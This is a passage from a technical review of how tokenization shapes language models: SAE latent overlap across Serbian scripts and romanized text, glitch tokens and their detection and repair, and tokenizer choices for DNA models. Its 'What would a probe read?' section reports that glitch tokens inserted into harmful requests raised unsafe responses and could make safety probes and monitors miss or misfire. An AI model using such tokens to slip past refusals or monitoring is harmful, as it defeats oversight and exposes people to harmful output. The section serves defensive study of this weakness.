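This is a large improvement for a small loss of accuracy. It is unclear whether Matryoshka SAEs also have fewer single-token latents. Cho and colleagues counted 162 in a Matryoshka SAE with 16,384 latents and 156 in a BatchTopK SAE of the same size, but their 1% limit capped each count at about 164.

Google DeepMind used Matryoshka training for its next set of SAEs, which it trained on the Gemma 3 models (*Gemma Scope 2*; McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025). Researchers have since used these SAEs to study what happens when the same sentence is tokenized differently.

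### One sentence in two scripts

Serbian has two alphabets, Latin and Cyrillic, and a simple rule converts one into the other. A sentence can therefore keep its language, wording and meaning while nearly all its tokens change. Karne (2026), in *One Language, Two Scripts*, used this to test whether latents depend on the tokens. The measure is Jaccard overlap:

overlap = latents active in both texts / latents active in either text

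If two texts each activate 22 latents and share 19, they activate 25 distinct latents between them, so the overlap is 19/25 = 0.76. Across five Gemma 3 models, the same sentence in the two scripts had an average overlap of 0.58, compared with 0.28 for unrelated sentences. A paraphrase in the same script scored 0.54, so changing the alphabet made slightly less difference than changing the words. The gap between the same sentence in the two scripts and unrelated sentences was wider in the largest model (0.65 and 0.21) than in the smallest (0.50 and about 0.42).

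That experiment used only 30 sets of sentences. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) followed it with 300 professionally translated sentences and their paraphrases, which native speakers checked. The table shows average overlaps across all layers of Gemma-3-27B.

| Texts compared | What differs | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Serbian Latin and Serbian Cyrillic | Script | 0.73 |
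| English and an English paraphrase | Wording | 0.63 |
| Serbian and Russian, both in Cyrillic | Language | 0.50 |
| English and a Russian paraphrase | Script, wording and language | 0.39 |
| English and an unrelated Russian sentence | All of these and meaning | 0.13 |

Different tokens can activate mostly the same latents. In Llama-3.1-8B, whose SAEs come from another project, the overlap between scripts was lower, at 0.48. The difference could come from the model, its tokenizer or its SAEs.

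Both experiments read only the activation at the last token of each sentence. Karne's example sentences end in a full stop, which is probably the same token in both scripts. This shared token doesn't explain the high overlap, because the unrelated sentences provide a baseline for it. But the results cover only the information the model has accumulated by the end of a sentence, and they don't show whether the latents at each word also match.

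Karne argues that tokenization has little effect on the overlap, because the difference in token count between the two versions explains only 3% of the variation in overlap. But this tests only the effect of the number of tokens. The tokens themselves differ in every pair, which could lower all the overlaps without showing up in the correlation.

### Do the labels hold?

Most researchers know a latent by its label. Neuronpedia, an online directory, uses language models to write these labels from the texts that activate each latent most strongly. Karne tested whether labels that describe content, such as "Olympic athletes", still predict when a latent activates in another language or script.

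The test used latents that activated on both an English sentence and a Russian paraphrase of it. A miss means that such a latent didn't activate on another version of the same sentence. The shares of web pages are rough estimates, and those for Serbian assume 70% of Serbian text is in Latin script.

| Version of the sentence | Share of web pages | Tokens per word | Misses, layer 16 | Misses, layer 53 |
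|---|---|---|---|---|
| English paraphrase | 40–45% | 1.2 | 14.8% | 7.3% |
| Russian | 6–7% | 1.9 | 16.6% | 15.4% |
| Serbian, Latin | 0.14–0.19% | 2.0 | 20.8% | 25.6% |
| Serbian, Cyrillic | 0.06–0.08% | 2.3 | 21.3% | 34.6% |

The comparison favors English and Russian, because latents were included only if they activated on another sentence in each of those languages. Comparing the two Serbian scripts is fairer. The latents miss both scripts about equally often in layer 16, but by layer 53 they miss Cyrillic 1.35 times as often as Latin. For example, the "Olympic athletes" latent activates on a sentence about a Polish skier in English, Russian and Serbian Latin, but not in Serbian Cyrillic.

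Karne suggests that latents are less reliable on forms of text that are rare in training. The order of the rows fits this, but tokens per word also rise in the same order. The effects of rarity and token count are hard to separate because BPE splits rarer text into more pieces.

Many of the misses may not be failures to detect the concept. In a manual check of 60 misses, only 58% of the sentences contained the labelled concept even partly. For the rest, the label also didn't explain why the latent had activated on the English and Russian versions. A latent could also activate at the relevant word but not at the end of the sentence, so a monitor that takes the maximum over all tokens might miss fewer cases.

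### Romanized text

Another experiment with scripts seems to give the opposite result. In *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) converted Hindi, Chinese and other languages into Latin letters. The overlap in active latents was usually below 0.3 between the original and romanized versions, and near zero between romanized text and English. Even romanized Hindi with and without accents activated largely separate sets of latents.

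However, they compared only latents that respond mainly to one or a few languages, which they identified by measuring how often each latent activates in each language. A latent that activates for "Olympic athletes" in every language would be excluded. If two versions of a sentence share 19 of their 22 active latents, this method might compare only the three that differ. Both results can therefore be right, because latents for content may be largely shared while latents that identify a language depend on its script.

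Romanized Hindi is also probably much rarer in training data than Hindi in its own script, while both Serbian scripts are in everyday use. The larger models seem to understand romanized text despite its rarity, since they could translate it fairly well, but they still showed low overlap. A model could learn enough to translate a rare form without learning to represent it the same way as the common one.

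Shuffling the words of a sentence had less effect than romanizing it. After shuffling, the overlap in latents often stayed above 0.7 for languages with distinctive scripts, such as Chinese and Thai. Shuffling keeps most of the tokens, while romanizing replaces them, which suggests that these latents respond to surface form. This comparison can't distinguish the effect of the tokens from that of the script, because changing the script always changes the tokens too.

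### Tokenizer, SAE or training data

The studies differ in which possible causes they control.

| Study | Tokenizer | SAE width and sparsity | Frequency in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chanin and colleagues | Same throughout | Both varied; both affect absorption | Not controlled |
| Cho and colleagues | Changes with the model | Width varied in GPT-2; wider SAEs have more single-token latents | Not controlled |
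| Dooms and Wilhelm | Same within each model | Sparsity varied with the width fixed | Measured for tokens; SAEs reconstruct common ones better |
| Bussmann and colleagues | Same within each model | Both varied; Matryoshka training reduces absorption | Not controlled |
| Karne, 300 sentences | Same within each model, but different tokens for each script | Both varied; overlaps keep the same order | Estimated, not tested |
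| Verma and colleagues | Same within each model, but different tokens for each script | Not varied | Not controlled |

The evidence is strongest for the SAE as the cause of the splitting. Matryoshka training cut the absorption rate by about 90% with the model, tokenizer and number of active latents held fixed. But the SAE can't be the only cause, because Verma and colleagues found similarly low overlap when they compared the model's own neurons.

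Matryoshka training may partly explain the high overlap between Serbian scripts, since Karne used Gemma Scope 2 for the main results. An SAE with less splitting would probably have more latents that cover both scripts. The romanization study used SAEs from other projects, so the two studies differ in their SAEs as well as in their languages and choice of latents.

None of these studies compared the latents of models that differ only in their tokenizers. Researchers could do this by training SAEs of the same width and sparsity on each TokSuite model and measuring absorption for words that one tokenizer keeps whole and another splits. If a latent for "starts with S" had exceptions mainly for words with their own tokens, and those exceptions changed with the vocabulary, the tokenizer would be the likely cause.

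## What are glitch tokens, and what happens inside a model that reads one?

A vocabulary can contain entries that almost never appeared in the model's training data. When one appears in a prompt, the model may misread the text or fail to repeat it. In early 2023, ChatGPT repeated "SolidGoldMagikarp" as "distribute". Researchers call such entries glitch tokens, but they disagree about how badly a model must handle a token for it to count as one. The share of a typical vocabulary that qualifies ranges from less than 1% under the narrowest definition to more than 10% under the widest.

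### SolidGoldMagikarp

Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) found these tokens by accident when they sorted the embeddings of GPT models into clusters and looked up the token nearest the centre of each one. The same odd strings kept appearing, and many of them were unusually close to the average of all 50,257 embeddings.

Rumbelow and Watkins then asked a version of GPT-3 to repeat every token in the vocabulary, and gave ChatGPT the few thousand that GPT-3 got wrong. ChatGPT failed on 374 of them. They called about 133 of these "truly weird" and the other 241 "merely confused".

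| Token | ChatGPT's repetition | Group |
|---|---|---|
| SolidGoldMagikarp | distribute | Truly weird |
| TheNitromeFan | 182 | Truly weird |
| bsite | website | Merely confused |
| ignty | sovereignty | Merely confused |

The confused cases are mostly word fragments that rarely appear on their own. In the weird cases, the model seems unable to identify the string at all.

Readers who commented on *solidgoldmagikarp plus prompt generation*, the LessWrong copy of the post, traced several of the names to users of r/counting, a Reddit forum where people count upwards, one number per comment. Some had posted tens of thousands of times or more. The tokenizer probably learned from text that included these threads, which made the usernames common enough to become tokens, and OpenAI probably removed most of the threads before it trained the model. A few may have remained in the training data. One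 reader noticed that ChatGPT sometimes treats the usernames as numbers, as it did with "TheNitromeFan".

### Two routes to an unused token

A token can go almost unused when the tokenizer and the model learn from different text, as with the usernames. BPE also produces unused tokens when both learn from the same text.

In the toy corpus of Sennrich and colleagues, the first merge creates "es" and the second joins it to "t". Every "es" in the corpus comes before a "t", so after the second merge "es" no longer occurs by itself. It stays in the vocabulary because the tokenizer builds "est" from it. Five merges create five new tokens, three of which ("es", "est" and "lo") never appear in the tokenized corpus. A model trained on that corpus would learn nothing about them.

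GPT-2's vocabulary contains many chains of tokens in which each token is part of the next. BPE numbers tokens in the order it creates them, and tokens 40,240 to 40,242 are "oreAndOnline", "InstoreAndOnline" and "BuyableInstoreAndOnline". The longest string probably comes from the code of shopping websites, where the shorter pieces rarely appear outside it. All three tokens are on Rumbelow and Watkins's list of weird tokens.

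Ordinary words also leave such fragments in the vocabulary. The tokenizer of Qwen3.8, a recent Chinese model, forms "rastructure" as an intermediate step in building "Infrastructure". The model receives this fragment only if someone writes it without the letters that normally precede it, for instance after a misplaced space.

### Finding unused tokens in the weights

Unused tokens leave a trace in the model's weights. Besides its embedding table, a language model has an output table, which it uses to score each possible next token. Some models use one table for both. Write *u*ᵥ for the output vector of token *v* and *h* for the last layer's activation. The score of *v* is *u*ᵥ · *h*, and the gradient of the loss is:

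∂loss/∂*u*ᵥ = (*p*ᵥ − *y*ᵥ) *h*

Here *p*ᵥ is the probability the model gives *v*, and *y*ᵥ is 1 if *v* comes next and 0 otherwise. For a token that never occurs, *y*ᵥ is always 0, so every training step pushes *u*ᵥ away from *h*. These pushes have the same directions for all unused tokens, which tends to bring their vectors closer together. If the embedding table is separate, a token that never occurs gets no gradient there. Its embedding stays where it started, or shrinks if training includes weight decay, which pulls all weights slightly towards zero.

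Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, used these traces to search for under-trained tokens. They ranked tokens by the length of their input embeddings, or by the cosine distance between their output vectors and those of tokens known to be unused. They then prompted the model to repeat the most suspicious ones. In Llama 3 8B, they tested 2,540 tokens and confirmed that 556, or 0.4% of the vocabulary, were under-trained. In most models, they confirmed between 0.1% and 1% of the vocabulary as under-trained.

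Two other detection methods from 2024 are now outdated, but they established much of what researchers know about these tokens. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models*, tested seven models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, and found 7,895 glitch tokens across three tokenizers. The embeddings of these tokens tend to cluster, so their tool, GlitchHunter, searches near the tokens it has already found. It missed more than a third of the glitch tokens on average. *GlitchMiner* (2024) searches for tokens that leave the model most uncertain about what comes next, so it doesn't rely on such patterns in the embeddings.

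### Abnormal activations

The second tool, GlitchProber, uses measurements taken after the embedding. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2024) asked Llama-2-7B-chat to repeat each of its 32,000 tokens, and it failed on 6,425. They then compared the model's internal values on prompts with those tokens and on an equal number of prompts with normal tokens. At each layer, they recorded the attention weights (how strongly the model attends to each position) and the values inside the feed-forward part.

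When reduced to two dimensions, the feed-forward values for normal tokens form a compact cloud, but those for glitch tokens scatter widely. The attention weights also differ. In one example from Qwen-7B-Chat, most weights for normal tokens lie between 0 and 0.2, while those for glitch tokens concentrate between 0.8 and 1.

In Llama 2, the gap between the two groups is largest in layers 19 to 31 of 32. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a small disturbance grows as it passes through the network. Activations usually get larger with depth anyway, which may explain part of the increase in the feed-forward values, but not the increase in the attention weights, which can't exceed 1.

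The two groups differ in other ways besides whether the model can repeat them. Li and colleagues found that 46% of the glitch tokens in the same Llama model contain characters outside basic English text, such as "é". Some of the abnormal activity could therefore be the model's normal response to rare characters or fragments of foreign words.

Zhang and colleagues trained a classifier on these internal values for a random 10% of the vocabulary and applied it to the rest. Across five models, it found 64% of the glitch tokens, compared with 27% for GlitchHunter in the same test. It raised no false alarms, but only because the tool prompts the model to repeat each flagged token and drops those the model repeats correctly.

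### How many glitch tokens are there?

The most thorough count comes from October 2026. Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *GlitchPatch*, gave every entry in the vocabularies of ten models three tests:

- repeat the string exactly;
- spell it out, one character at a time;
- count its characters.

The prompts come from GlitchQuiz, a set of tests that several of the same researchers had introduced in *One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel* (2026). A token that fails any of the three tests counts as a glitch token. By this standard, 17.17% of Llama 3.1 8B's vocabulary and 11.86% of Qwen3.8-27B's are glitch tokens.

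This definition is far broader than "under-trained". Subword models have to learn spelling and length indirectly, so a model may understand a token and still miscount its letters. The table compares the definitions. Its figure for under-trained tokens comes from Land and Bartolo and is for the slightly older Llama 3 8B.

| Definition | Llama 3 or 3.1, 8B | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Under-trained | 556 (0.4%) | – |
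| Fails repetition | 11,733 (9.1%) | 16,884 (6.8%) |
| Fails repetition or spelling | 16,579 (12.9%) | 23,706 (9.5%) |
| Fails any of the three tests | 22,026 (17.2%) | 29,451 (11.9%) |

Even the repetition test finds about 20 times as many tokens as Land and Bartolo did. They tested only tokens with suspicious weights, so they would have skipped a fragment such as "bsite" if its embedding looked normal.

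Tang and colleagues defend the length test on the grounds that each model passes it for at least 80% of its vocabulary, so a failure must have something to do with the token. The model's general ability matters too. Llama 3.1 70B has the same vocabulary as the 8B model and only 14% fewer repetition failures (10,049), but it has less than half as many tokens that fail only the length test (2,390, compared with 5,447). Li and colleagues' results point the same way. The 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2 share a tokenizer, yet only about a third of the glitch tokens found in either model were glitch tokens in both. The two models learned from the same text, so the overlap should have been much higher if under-training were the main cause.

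The comparison between Llama and Qwen says little about their tokenizers, because the models also differ in size and training data.

### Why deleting merges backfires

To stop the tokenizer from producing glitch tokens, Tang and colleagues deleted the last merge behind each one, so that the model would receive the two smaller pieces instead. They then reran the three tests on the whole vocabulary. The counts of repaired and newly failing tokens below are calculated from the percentages they report.

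| Model | Glitch tokens before | Repaired | Normal tokens that now fail | Glitch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22,026 | 8,100 | 10,300 | 17.17% → 18.91% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 29,451 | 12,000 | 14,200 | 11.86% → 12.74% |

The deletions repaired well over a third of the glitch tokens but broke an even larger number of normal tokens, because a fragment that is useless as input can be a necessary step in building a common word. For example, without the merge that creates "rastructure", the tokenizer can't build "Infrastructure". The word becomes three tokens, and Qwen3.8 fails the tests on it.

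Deleting earlier merges as well, which splits the tokens into finer pieces, broke even more normal tokens but didn't consistently repair more glitch tokens. Of the three levels that Tang and colleagues tried, the deepest worked best for Llama and the middle one worked best for Qwen.

### Replacing one token at a time

GlitchPatch leaves the tokenizer unchanged and uses a lookup table to replace each known glitch token in its output with other tokens that spell the same text. "Infrastructure" stays a single token because the tokenizer can still use "rastructure" to build it. If "rastructure" appears in the output, GlitchPatch replaces it with smaller tokens. Models handle unusual splits fairly well, so they can often read the result.

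The hard part is choosing the replacement. Any sequence of normal tokens that spells the string is a candidate, including splits that BPE would never produce, such as "ra" and "structure" if both are normal tokens. GlitchPatch estimates how reliable the pieces are, keeps the eight most promising candidates and tests them on the model with 12 prompts about repetition, spelling and length. Each candidate gets a score:

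*U* = *N*_fix/12 − 2 × *N*_reg/*m*₊ − 0.02 × Δ/8

*N*_fix is the number of prompts that failed with the original token and now succeed. *N*_reg is the number that succeeded and now fail, and *m*₊ is the number that succeeded originally. Δ is the number of extra tokens, which can't exceed eight.

Suppose the model answers 4 of the 12 prompts correctly with the original token. One candidate uses two extra tokens, fixes seven prompts and breaks one. Another uses three extra tokens, fixes six and breaks none.

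| Candidate | Gain | Penalty for broken prompts | Penalty for length | *U* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 7/12 = 0.583 | 2 × 1/4 = 0.500 | 0.005 | 0.078 |
| Second | 6/12 = 0.500 | 0 | 0.008 | 0.493 |

The second wins easily, although it fixes fewer prompts. The winner must also score above 0.05 and pass separate tests with new wording before it enters the table. Otherwise, the original token stays.

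Across the ten models, GlitchPatch repaired an average of 85.10% of glitch tokens, and the average glitch rate fell from 14.88% to 2.27%. Tang and colleagues compared GlitchPatch with three methods that change the model's internals.

| Method | What it changes | Glitch tokens repaired |
|---|---|---|
| GlitchProber | Feed-forward values | 24.6% |
| GlitchEdit | Embeddings of glitch tokens | 58.4% |
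| GlitchCleaner | Adds a small trained network | 70.7% |
| GlitchPatch | Input tokens | 85.1% |

Zhang and colleagues had reported a repair rate of 50% for GlitchProber, but on older models and with the repetition test alone.

GlitchPatch, which chooses a split for each token separately, repaired 87.5% of Qwen3.8's glitch tokens, compared with 51% when every token was spelled out in bytes. Allowing only splits from each token's own merge history repaired 73.8%. About 5% of the model's glitch tokens have no replacement because they are single bytes or other short pieces that no combination of normal tokens can spell.

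The headline figure somewhat overstates how well the method works, because GlitchPatch selects replacements using the same three kinds of task as the final test, though worded differently. Tang and colleagues also tested the replacements on tasks that weren't used to select them: answering questions about a named thing, copying a sentence and completing code. On inputs containing glitch tokens, average accuracy across five models rose from 45.2% to 67.8%. In one example, a model that received "fortawesome" as a single glitch token described a game about building forts. With the replacement, it correctly described a library of icons.

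These comparisons isolate the effect of tokenization unusually well because both runs use the same model and text and differ only in how one string is split into tokens.

The repair rarely makes a difference in ordinary use. Only 1.9% of the questions in four standard benchmarks contained a glitch token. Across all ten models, GlitchPatch replaced tokens in 489 cases and changed the result in seven, correcting five wrong answers and introducing two errors. Most tokens that fail one of the three tests seem to do little harm unless the task depends on the exact string.

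### Bytes that text never uses

A byte-level model has no merges, so it can't have leftover ones, but its vocabulary still contains unused entries. UTF-8, the standard way of storing text as bytes, never uses 13 of the 256 possible byte values. Those 13 values make up 5% of ByT5's 259-entry vocabulary, a larger share than under-trained tokens make up in most subword models.

BPE tokenizers that start from bytes inherit the same 13 entries for unused bytes. Rumbelow and Watkins printed the 50 tokens nearest to the average embedding in GPT-J, which uses GPT-2's tokenizer. Thirteen of them appear as unreadable symbols, and their token IDs (124, 125 and 177 to 187) match those of the unused bytes. They lie right beside "SolidGoldMagikarp", which fits the idea that the model hardly ever saw that token either.

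The 13 unused bytes are much less of a practical problem because no valid text contains them. A user can trigger a glitch token in a BPE model just by typing a name, but only corrupted or deliberately malformed data could give a byte-level model one of these bytes.

Unigram tokenizers may have fewer leftover fragments than BPE, because a piece that occurs only inside a longer one adds very little to the likelihood of the training text, so training will probably discard it. Land and Bartolo didn't test any Unigram models, so this is a guess. A Unigram tokenizer could still have unused tokens if it was trained on different text from the model.

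### What would a probe read?

None of these studies ran a safety probe on text containing glitch tokens, but their results suggest two ways a probe could fail.

The activation at a glitch token may contain little information about the token's string. If two under-trained tokens have almost the same embedding, the model receives almost the same input for both, so a probe has little to distinguish them by. The probe's score would then depend mostly on the surrounding text. It could also be erratic, given how widely the internal values scatter in Zhang and colleagues' experiments. A monitor that takes the highest score over all tokens would be the most prone to false alarms, because a single abnormal activation can trigger it.

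The damage also spreads to later positions. Tang and colleagues measured how well the models predicted the 32 tokens after a glitch token, which are the same with and without the repair. The repair lowered the loss on these tokens by 3.8% on average, so at least some of the later activations must have changed. A glitch token could therefore affect a probe that reads only the last token of a prompt, even if the glitch token appears much earlier in the text.

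Glitch tokens can also change safety behaviour. When Tang and colleagues inserted them into harmful requests, the models gave unsafe responses to 23.4% of the requests. The figure was 6.1% when GlitchPatch replaced the glitch tokens with other tokens for the same text. Without the replacements, either the models didn't recognise many of the requests as harmful, or they recognised the harm and failed to refuse. A probe for harmful requests would probably miss the first kind of case but could still catch the second. Running a probe on the same requests with and without the replacements would show which is more common, and any difference in its scores would come from the tokenization alone.

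A monitor could detect known glitch tokens without a probe by looking up the ID of each token in the prompt, which the tokenizer already outputs, in a table and sending any matches for a second check. Such a table is valid only for the model tested to build it. Tang and colleagues advise rebuilding theirs whenever the weights or the tokenizer change, a process that took between 22 minutes and about two hours for the models in their study.

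## How does the choice of tokens shape models of DNA?

A tokenizer for English can start from words, but DNA has no spaces or other obvious units, so developers have tried very different schemes. Evo 2, trained on 9 trillion letters (*Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, 2026), uses single letters as tokens. DNABERT uses overlapping k-mers, the Nucleotide Transformer uses non-overlapping 6-mers, and DNABERT-2 and GROVER use BPE. Researchers still disagree about which scheme works best, and they know even less about how the tokens affect the features a model forms.

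### One small gene, four ways

The sequence ATGCGTACCTGA is a tiny but complete gene. Cells read genes in groups of three letters, called codons. Here ATG means "start", CGT and ACC each stand for a building block of a protein, and TGA means "stop". The table shows how adding a G to the front or changing the sixth letter from T to C affects the tokens.

| Scheme | Tokens | G added at the front | Sixth letter changed |
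|---|---|---|---|
| Single letters | A, T, G, C, G, T, A, C, C, T, G, A | All 12 stay | 1 of 12 changes |
| Overlapping 6-mers | ATGCGT, TGCGTA, GCGTAC, CGTACC, GTACCT, TACCTG, ACCTGA | All 7 stay | 6 of 7 change |
| Non-overlapping 6-mers | ATGCGT, ACCTGA | Both change, to GATGCG and TACCTG, with A left over | 1 of 2 changes |
| BPE with one merge | A, TG, C, G, T, A, C, C, TG, A | All 10 stay | 1 of 10 changes |

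The BPE row uses a toy vocabulary learned from this sequence alone, where "T G" is the only pair that occurs twice. With a real BPE vocabulary, an edit may also change how a few nearby letters are split, but tokens further away usually stay the same.

If DNA is split into non-overlapping 6-mers, adding one letter at the front shifts every token boundary, so the model has to learn that two completely different lists of tokens can represent nearly the same DNA. Overlapping 6-mers avoid this problem because the extra letter only adds one token and leaves the rest unchanged. However, most letters then belong to six tokens, so substituting one letter changes all six.

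The insertion also changes how non-overlapping 6-mers line up with codons. In the original sequence, each token is exactly two codons. After the insertion, every token cuts through codons, and it does so in the same place all along the gene because six is a multiple of three. *The DNA dialect*, a 2026 review, warns that such misalignment may limit what these models learn.

### How overlapping k-mers leak the answer

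DNABERT learns by masking, which means that training hides some tokens and the model predicts them from the tokens on both sides. With overlapping k-mers, the neighbours of a hidden token contain most of its letters. Zhou, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *DNABERT-2*, give a formula for how many k-mers still fit, where *l* and *r* are the distances to the nearest visible tokens on the left and right:

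options = 4^min(*l*, *r*, *k*, max(0, *l* + *r* − *k*))

If training hides a single token, *l* and *r* are both 1, so the exponent is 0 and only one k-mer fits. The model can copy the answer from the neighbouring tokens.

DNABERT therefore hides *k* neighbouring tokens at once, but this leaves only one letter to guess. If it splits the example into overlapping 4-mers and hides CGTA, GTAC, TACC and ACCT, the visible neighbours, GCGT and CCTG, reveal every letter except one A. The model then has to complete CGT?, GT?C, T?CC and ?CCT, so each hidden token has four possible values instead of 256.

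Sanabria, Hirsch and Poetsch (2024), in *Distinguishing word identity and sequence context in DNA language models*, found that DNABERT had learned to do this, giving almost all the probability to the four k-mers that fit. Its accuracy on 4-mers was about 54%, far above the 1 in 256 expected from guessing the whole 4-mer but only about twice the 25% expected from guessing the missing letter.

They then fine-tuned DNABERT to predict the next four letters after a stretch of 50, a task with no overlap to exploit. Accuracy fell to between 2.4% and 3.0%, compared with 0.4% for random guessing. They concluded that the model had learned very little about context. That may be too harsh, because DNA is hard for any model to predict. A model that got each letter right 40% of the time would get four in a row right only 2.6% of the time if its errors were independent. *GENERator* (Wu, Li and colleagues,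 2025) compares newer models and reports that their accuracy per letter was also around 40%.

DNABERT's embeddings provide the stronger evidence. Sanabria and colleagues found that the 256 tokens of the 4-mer model form 16 clusters, each containing tokens with the same two middle letters. The embeddings mostly represent how a token is spelled. That is enough for some biological tasks, such as distinguishing real promoters (the regions where cells start reading a gene) from shuffled copies, which DNABERT does with an F1 score of about 0.91.

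### BPE against k-mers

Zhou, Ji and colleagues proposed BPE as a remedy because its tokens don't overlap and an insertion has mostly local effects. To test it, they trained two masked models with the same design, data and number of steps, one using BPE and the other using overlapping 6-mers. Each vocabulary had about 4,100 entries. After fine-tuning on 28 classification datasets, the BPE model averaged 65.33 points and the 6-mer model 60.92. The BPE model scored higher on 21 of the 28.

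However, the two models learned from different amounts of DNA. A training example could have at most 128 tokens, which is about 640 letters with BPE but only 133 with overlapping 6-mers. The masking may also have put the 6-mer model at a disadvantage. DNABERT-2's training hides 15% of tokens independently, not in runs. If the 6-mer model was trained the same way, it could have worked out all but about one in 2,500 of the hidden tokens from their neighbours. Zhou, Ji and colleagues don't say whether it was.

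GROVER is another masked model that uses BPE, with a vocabulary built from 600 merges on the human genome. *DNA language model GROVER learns sequence context in the human genome* (2024) reports that GROVER outperformed other models at identifying parts of the genome and at predicting where proteins bind. Published DNA models usually also differ in size, design and training data, so this result can't be credited to BPE alone.

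Wu and colleagues got the opposite result with models that predict the next token. They trained models with the same design on the same dataset for 32,000 steps, changing only the tokenizer. Each model then received 1,024 tokens of DNA and wrote the next 30 letters. Random guessing would get 25% of the letters right.

| Tokenizer | Letters correct |
|---|---|
| BPE, 512 to 8,192 entries | Below 30% |
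| Single letters | 38.1% |
| Non-overlapping 6-mers | 43.2% |

Wu and colleagues tried every k-mer length from one to eight, and six worked best. But 1,024 tokens cover 6,144 letters for the 6-mer model and only 1,024 for the single-letter model, so the 6-mer model had more context and also saw more DNA in training. They defend the comparison on computational grounds. The computation for attention grows with the square of the number of tokens, so six times as many tokens would take 36 times as much.

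To see whether context explained the gap, they gave six times as much input to a single-letter model built on Mamba-2, a design that needs less compute. Its accuracy was 38.2%, almost the same as with the shorter input (37.8%). This suggests that more letters alone don't help, but Mamba-2 compresses everything it has read into a fixed-size summary, so a transformer might have used the extra context better.

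Single letters can work well in a large model. When every model was given the same 6,144 letters, the 7-billion-parameter Evo 2, which reads single letters, predicted 60% of the next letters correctly, and the 3-billion-parameter GENERator, which uses 6-mers, predicted 56%. At about a billion parameters each, GENERator scored 52% and Evo 2 scored 50%, and GENERator was about 19 times faster. These models also differ in training data and design.

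### Does the training objective explain the disagreement?

Wu and colleagues think that both sides are right and that BPE suits masked training but not next-token training. Suppose the next token is GCCT. The vocabulary probably also contains G, GC and GCC, which correctly match the start of GCCT, but next-token training penalizes the model for predicting them. They argue that masked training avoids this ambiguity because each hidden position has exactly one correct token.

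The argument is weaker than it looks. Next-token training also has exactly one correct token at each position. Zhou, Ji and colleagues present it as an advantage of BPE that a masked model has to work out the hidden token's length as well as its letters. English vocabularies have the same overlaps, such as "do" and "doctor", and next-token models with BPE handle English very well. Wu and colleagues reply that the ambiguity does more harm in DNA, but they didn't test this by training the same tokenizers with both masked and next-token training.

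If the objective alone explained the results, masked models that use BPE should do best. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *DNAMotifTokenizer*, using masked models with the same design, training data (the human genome) and amount of computation. The table shows average scores after fine-tuning. The last row gives accuracy and the others give the Matthews correlation, on which guessing scores 0. A perfect score is 1 on both measures.

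| Benchmark | Overlapping 3-mers | Overlapping 6-mers | Non-overlapping 6-mers | BPE, 4,096 entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GUE | 0.662 | 0.642 | 0.586 | 0.664 |
| Genomic Benchmarks | 0.700 | 0.720 | 0.644 | 0.701 |
| Nucleotide Transformer tasks | 0.656 | 0.670 | 0.615 | 0.584 |
| SCREEN | 0.916 | 0.833 | 0.895 | 0.872 |
| DART-Eval | 0.837 | 0.885 | 0.824 | 0.843 |

In Zhou, Wang and colleagues' results, an overlapping k-mer tokenizer has the best average score on four of the five benchmarks, and BPE leads on the fifth by only 0.002. They nevertheless conclude that BPE beat k-mers on four of the five. Overlapping 6-mers have a low average on SCREEN because the model scored 0.244 on one of its eight datasets, though it scored above 0.9 on the other seven. The overlapping k-mer models did this with less DNA, since 512 tokens cover about 515 letters with overlapping k-mers and roughly 2,500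 with BPE. Leakage in training evidently doesn't prevent a model from doing well after fine-tuning.

The effect of tokenization depends heavily on the task. On one dataset of splice sites, the exact points where cells cut and rejoin copies of genes, overlapping 3-mers scored 0.97, non-overlapping 6-mers 0.90 and BPE 0.58. A shift of one letter matters in this task, and long tokens of varying length may hide it. Reducing the BPE vocabulary from 4,096 to 1,024 entries, which makes tokens shorter, raised the score to 0.70. The 6-mers' lead over BPE across the 18 Nucleotide Transformer tasks comes entirely from three splice-site datasets. On the other 15, non-overlapping 6-mers average 0.553 and BPE 0.576.

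The training objective could still be part of the explanation. Non-overlapping 6-mers beat BPE by more than 13 percentage points in Wu and colleagues' next-token models, but lose to it on three of five benchmarks in the masked models. However, the first comparison scores the letters a model generates, while the second scores classification after fine-tuning, so BPE might be bad for generating DNA and adequate for classifying it, whatever the objective. No one appears to have trained models with the same set of tokenizers on both objectives and tested them all on both generation and classification.

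### A vocabulary of motifs

Zhou, Wang and colleagues also built a tokenizer, DNAMotifTokenizer, from biological knowledge. Proteins called transcription factors switch genes on and off by binding to short patterns in DNA called motifs. The tokenizer has a vocabulary of 827 motif sequences, all 64 3-mers, the single letters and a few special symbols. It moves along the DNA from left to right, matching motifs of four to 12 letters and using a 3-mer or a single letter where it finds none. It can also start a token up to two letters late if that gives a longer match.

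If several motifs match at the same position, the tokenizer picks one at random, so the same sequence can be split in different ways. The random version did better on all five benchmarks than versions that always took the longest or the shortest match. Wu and colleagues also start each training sequence at a random offset of zero to five letters, so that GENERator learns from different 6-mer splits of the same DNA. Varied splits may teach a model to depend less on where the token boundaries are, though neither group compared activations across splits.

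DNAMotifTokenizer beat every BPE tokenizer in the study on three of the five benchmarks, but BPE with a 1,024-entry vocabulary did better on the other two. The main comparison leaves out k-mers, and overlapping k-mers have higher averages than DNAMotifTokenizer on four of the five benchmarks. Using knowledge of motifs may improve on BPE, but these results don't show that it improves on k-mers, the simplest older method.

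### Motifs or tokens?

A latent that responds to a motif is more informative in a single-letter model than in one whose vocabulary contains the motif as a token. The single-letter model must have combined several letters to recognize the motif, whereas the other model's latent may only be detecting the token, like the latents for single words in language models.

DNA models that read one letter at a time seem to form latents for single letters as well as for biological patterns. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Structure in Small Gene Language Models* (2025) describes a sparse autoencoder for the third layer of HyenaDNA, a small model of the human genome. Some of the autoencoder's latents respond to one letter wherever it occurs, and others respond to the binding motifs of transcription factors.

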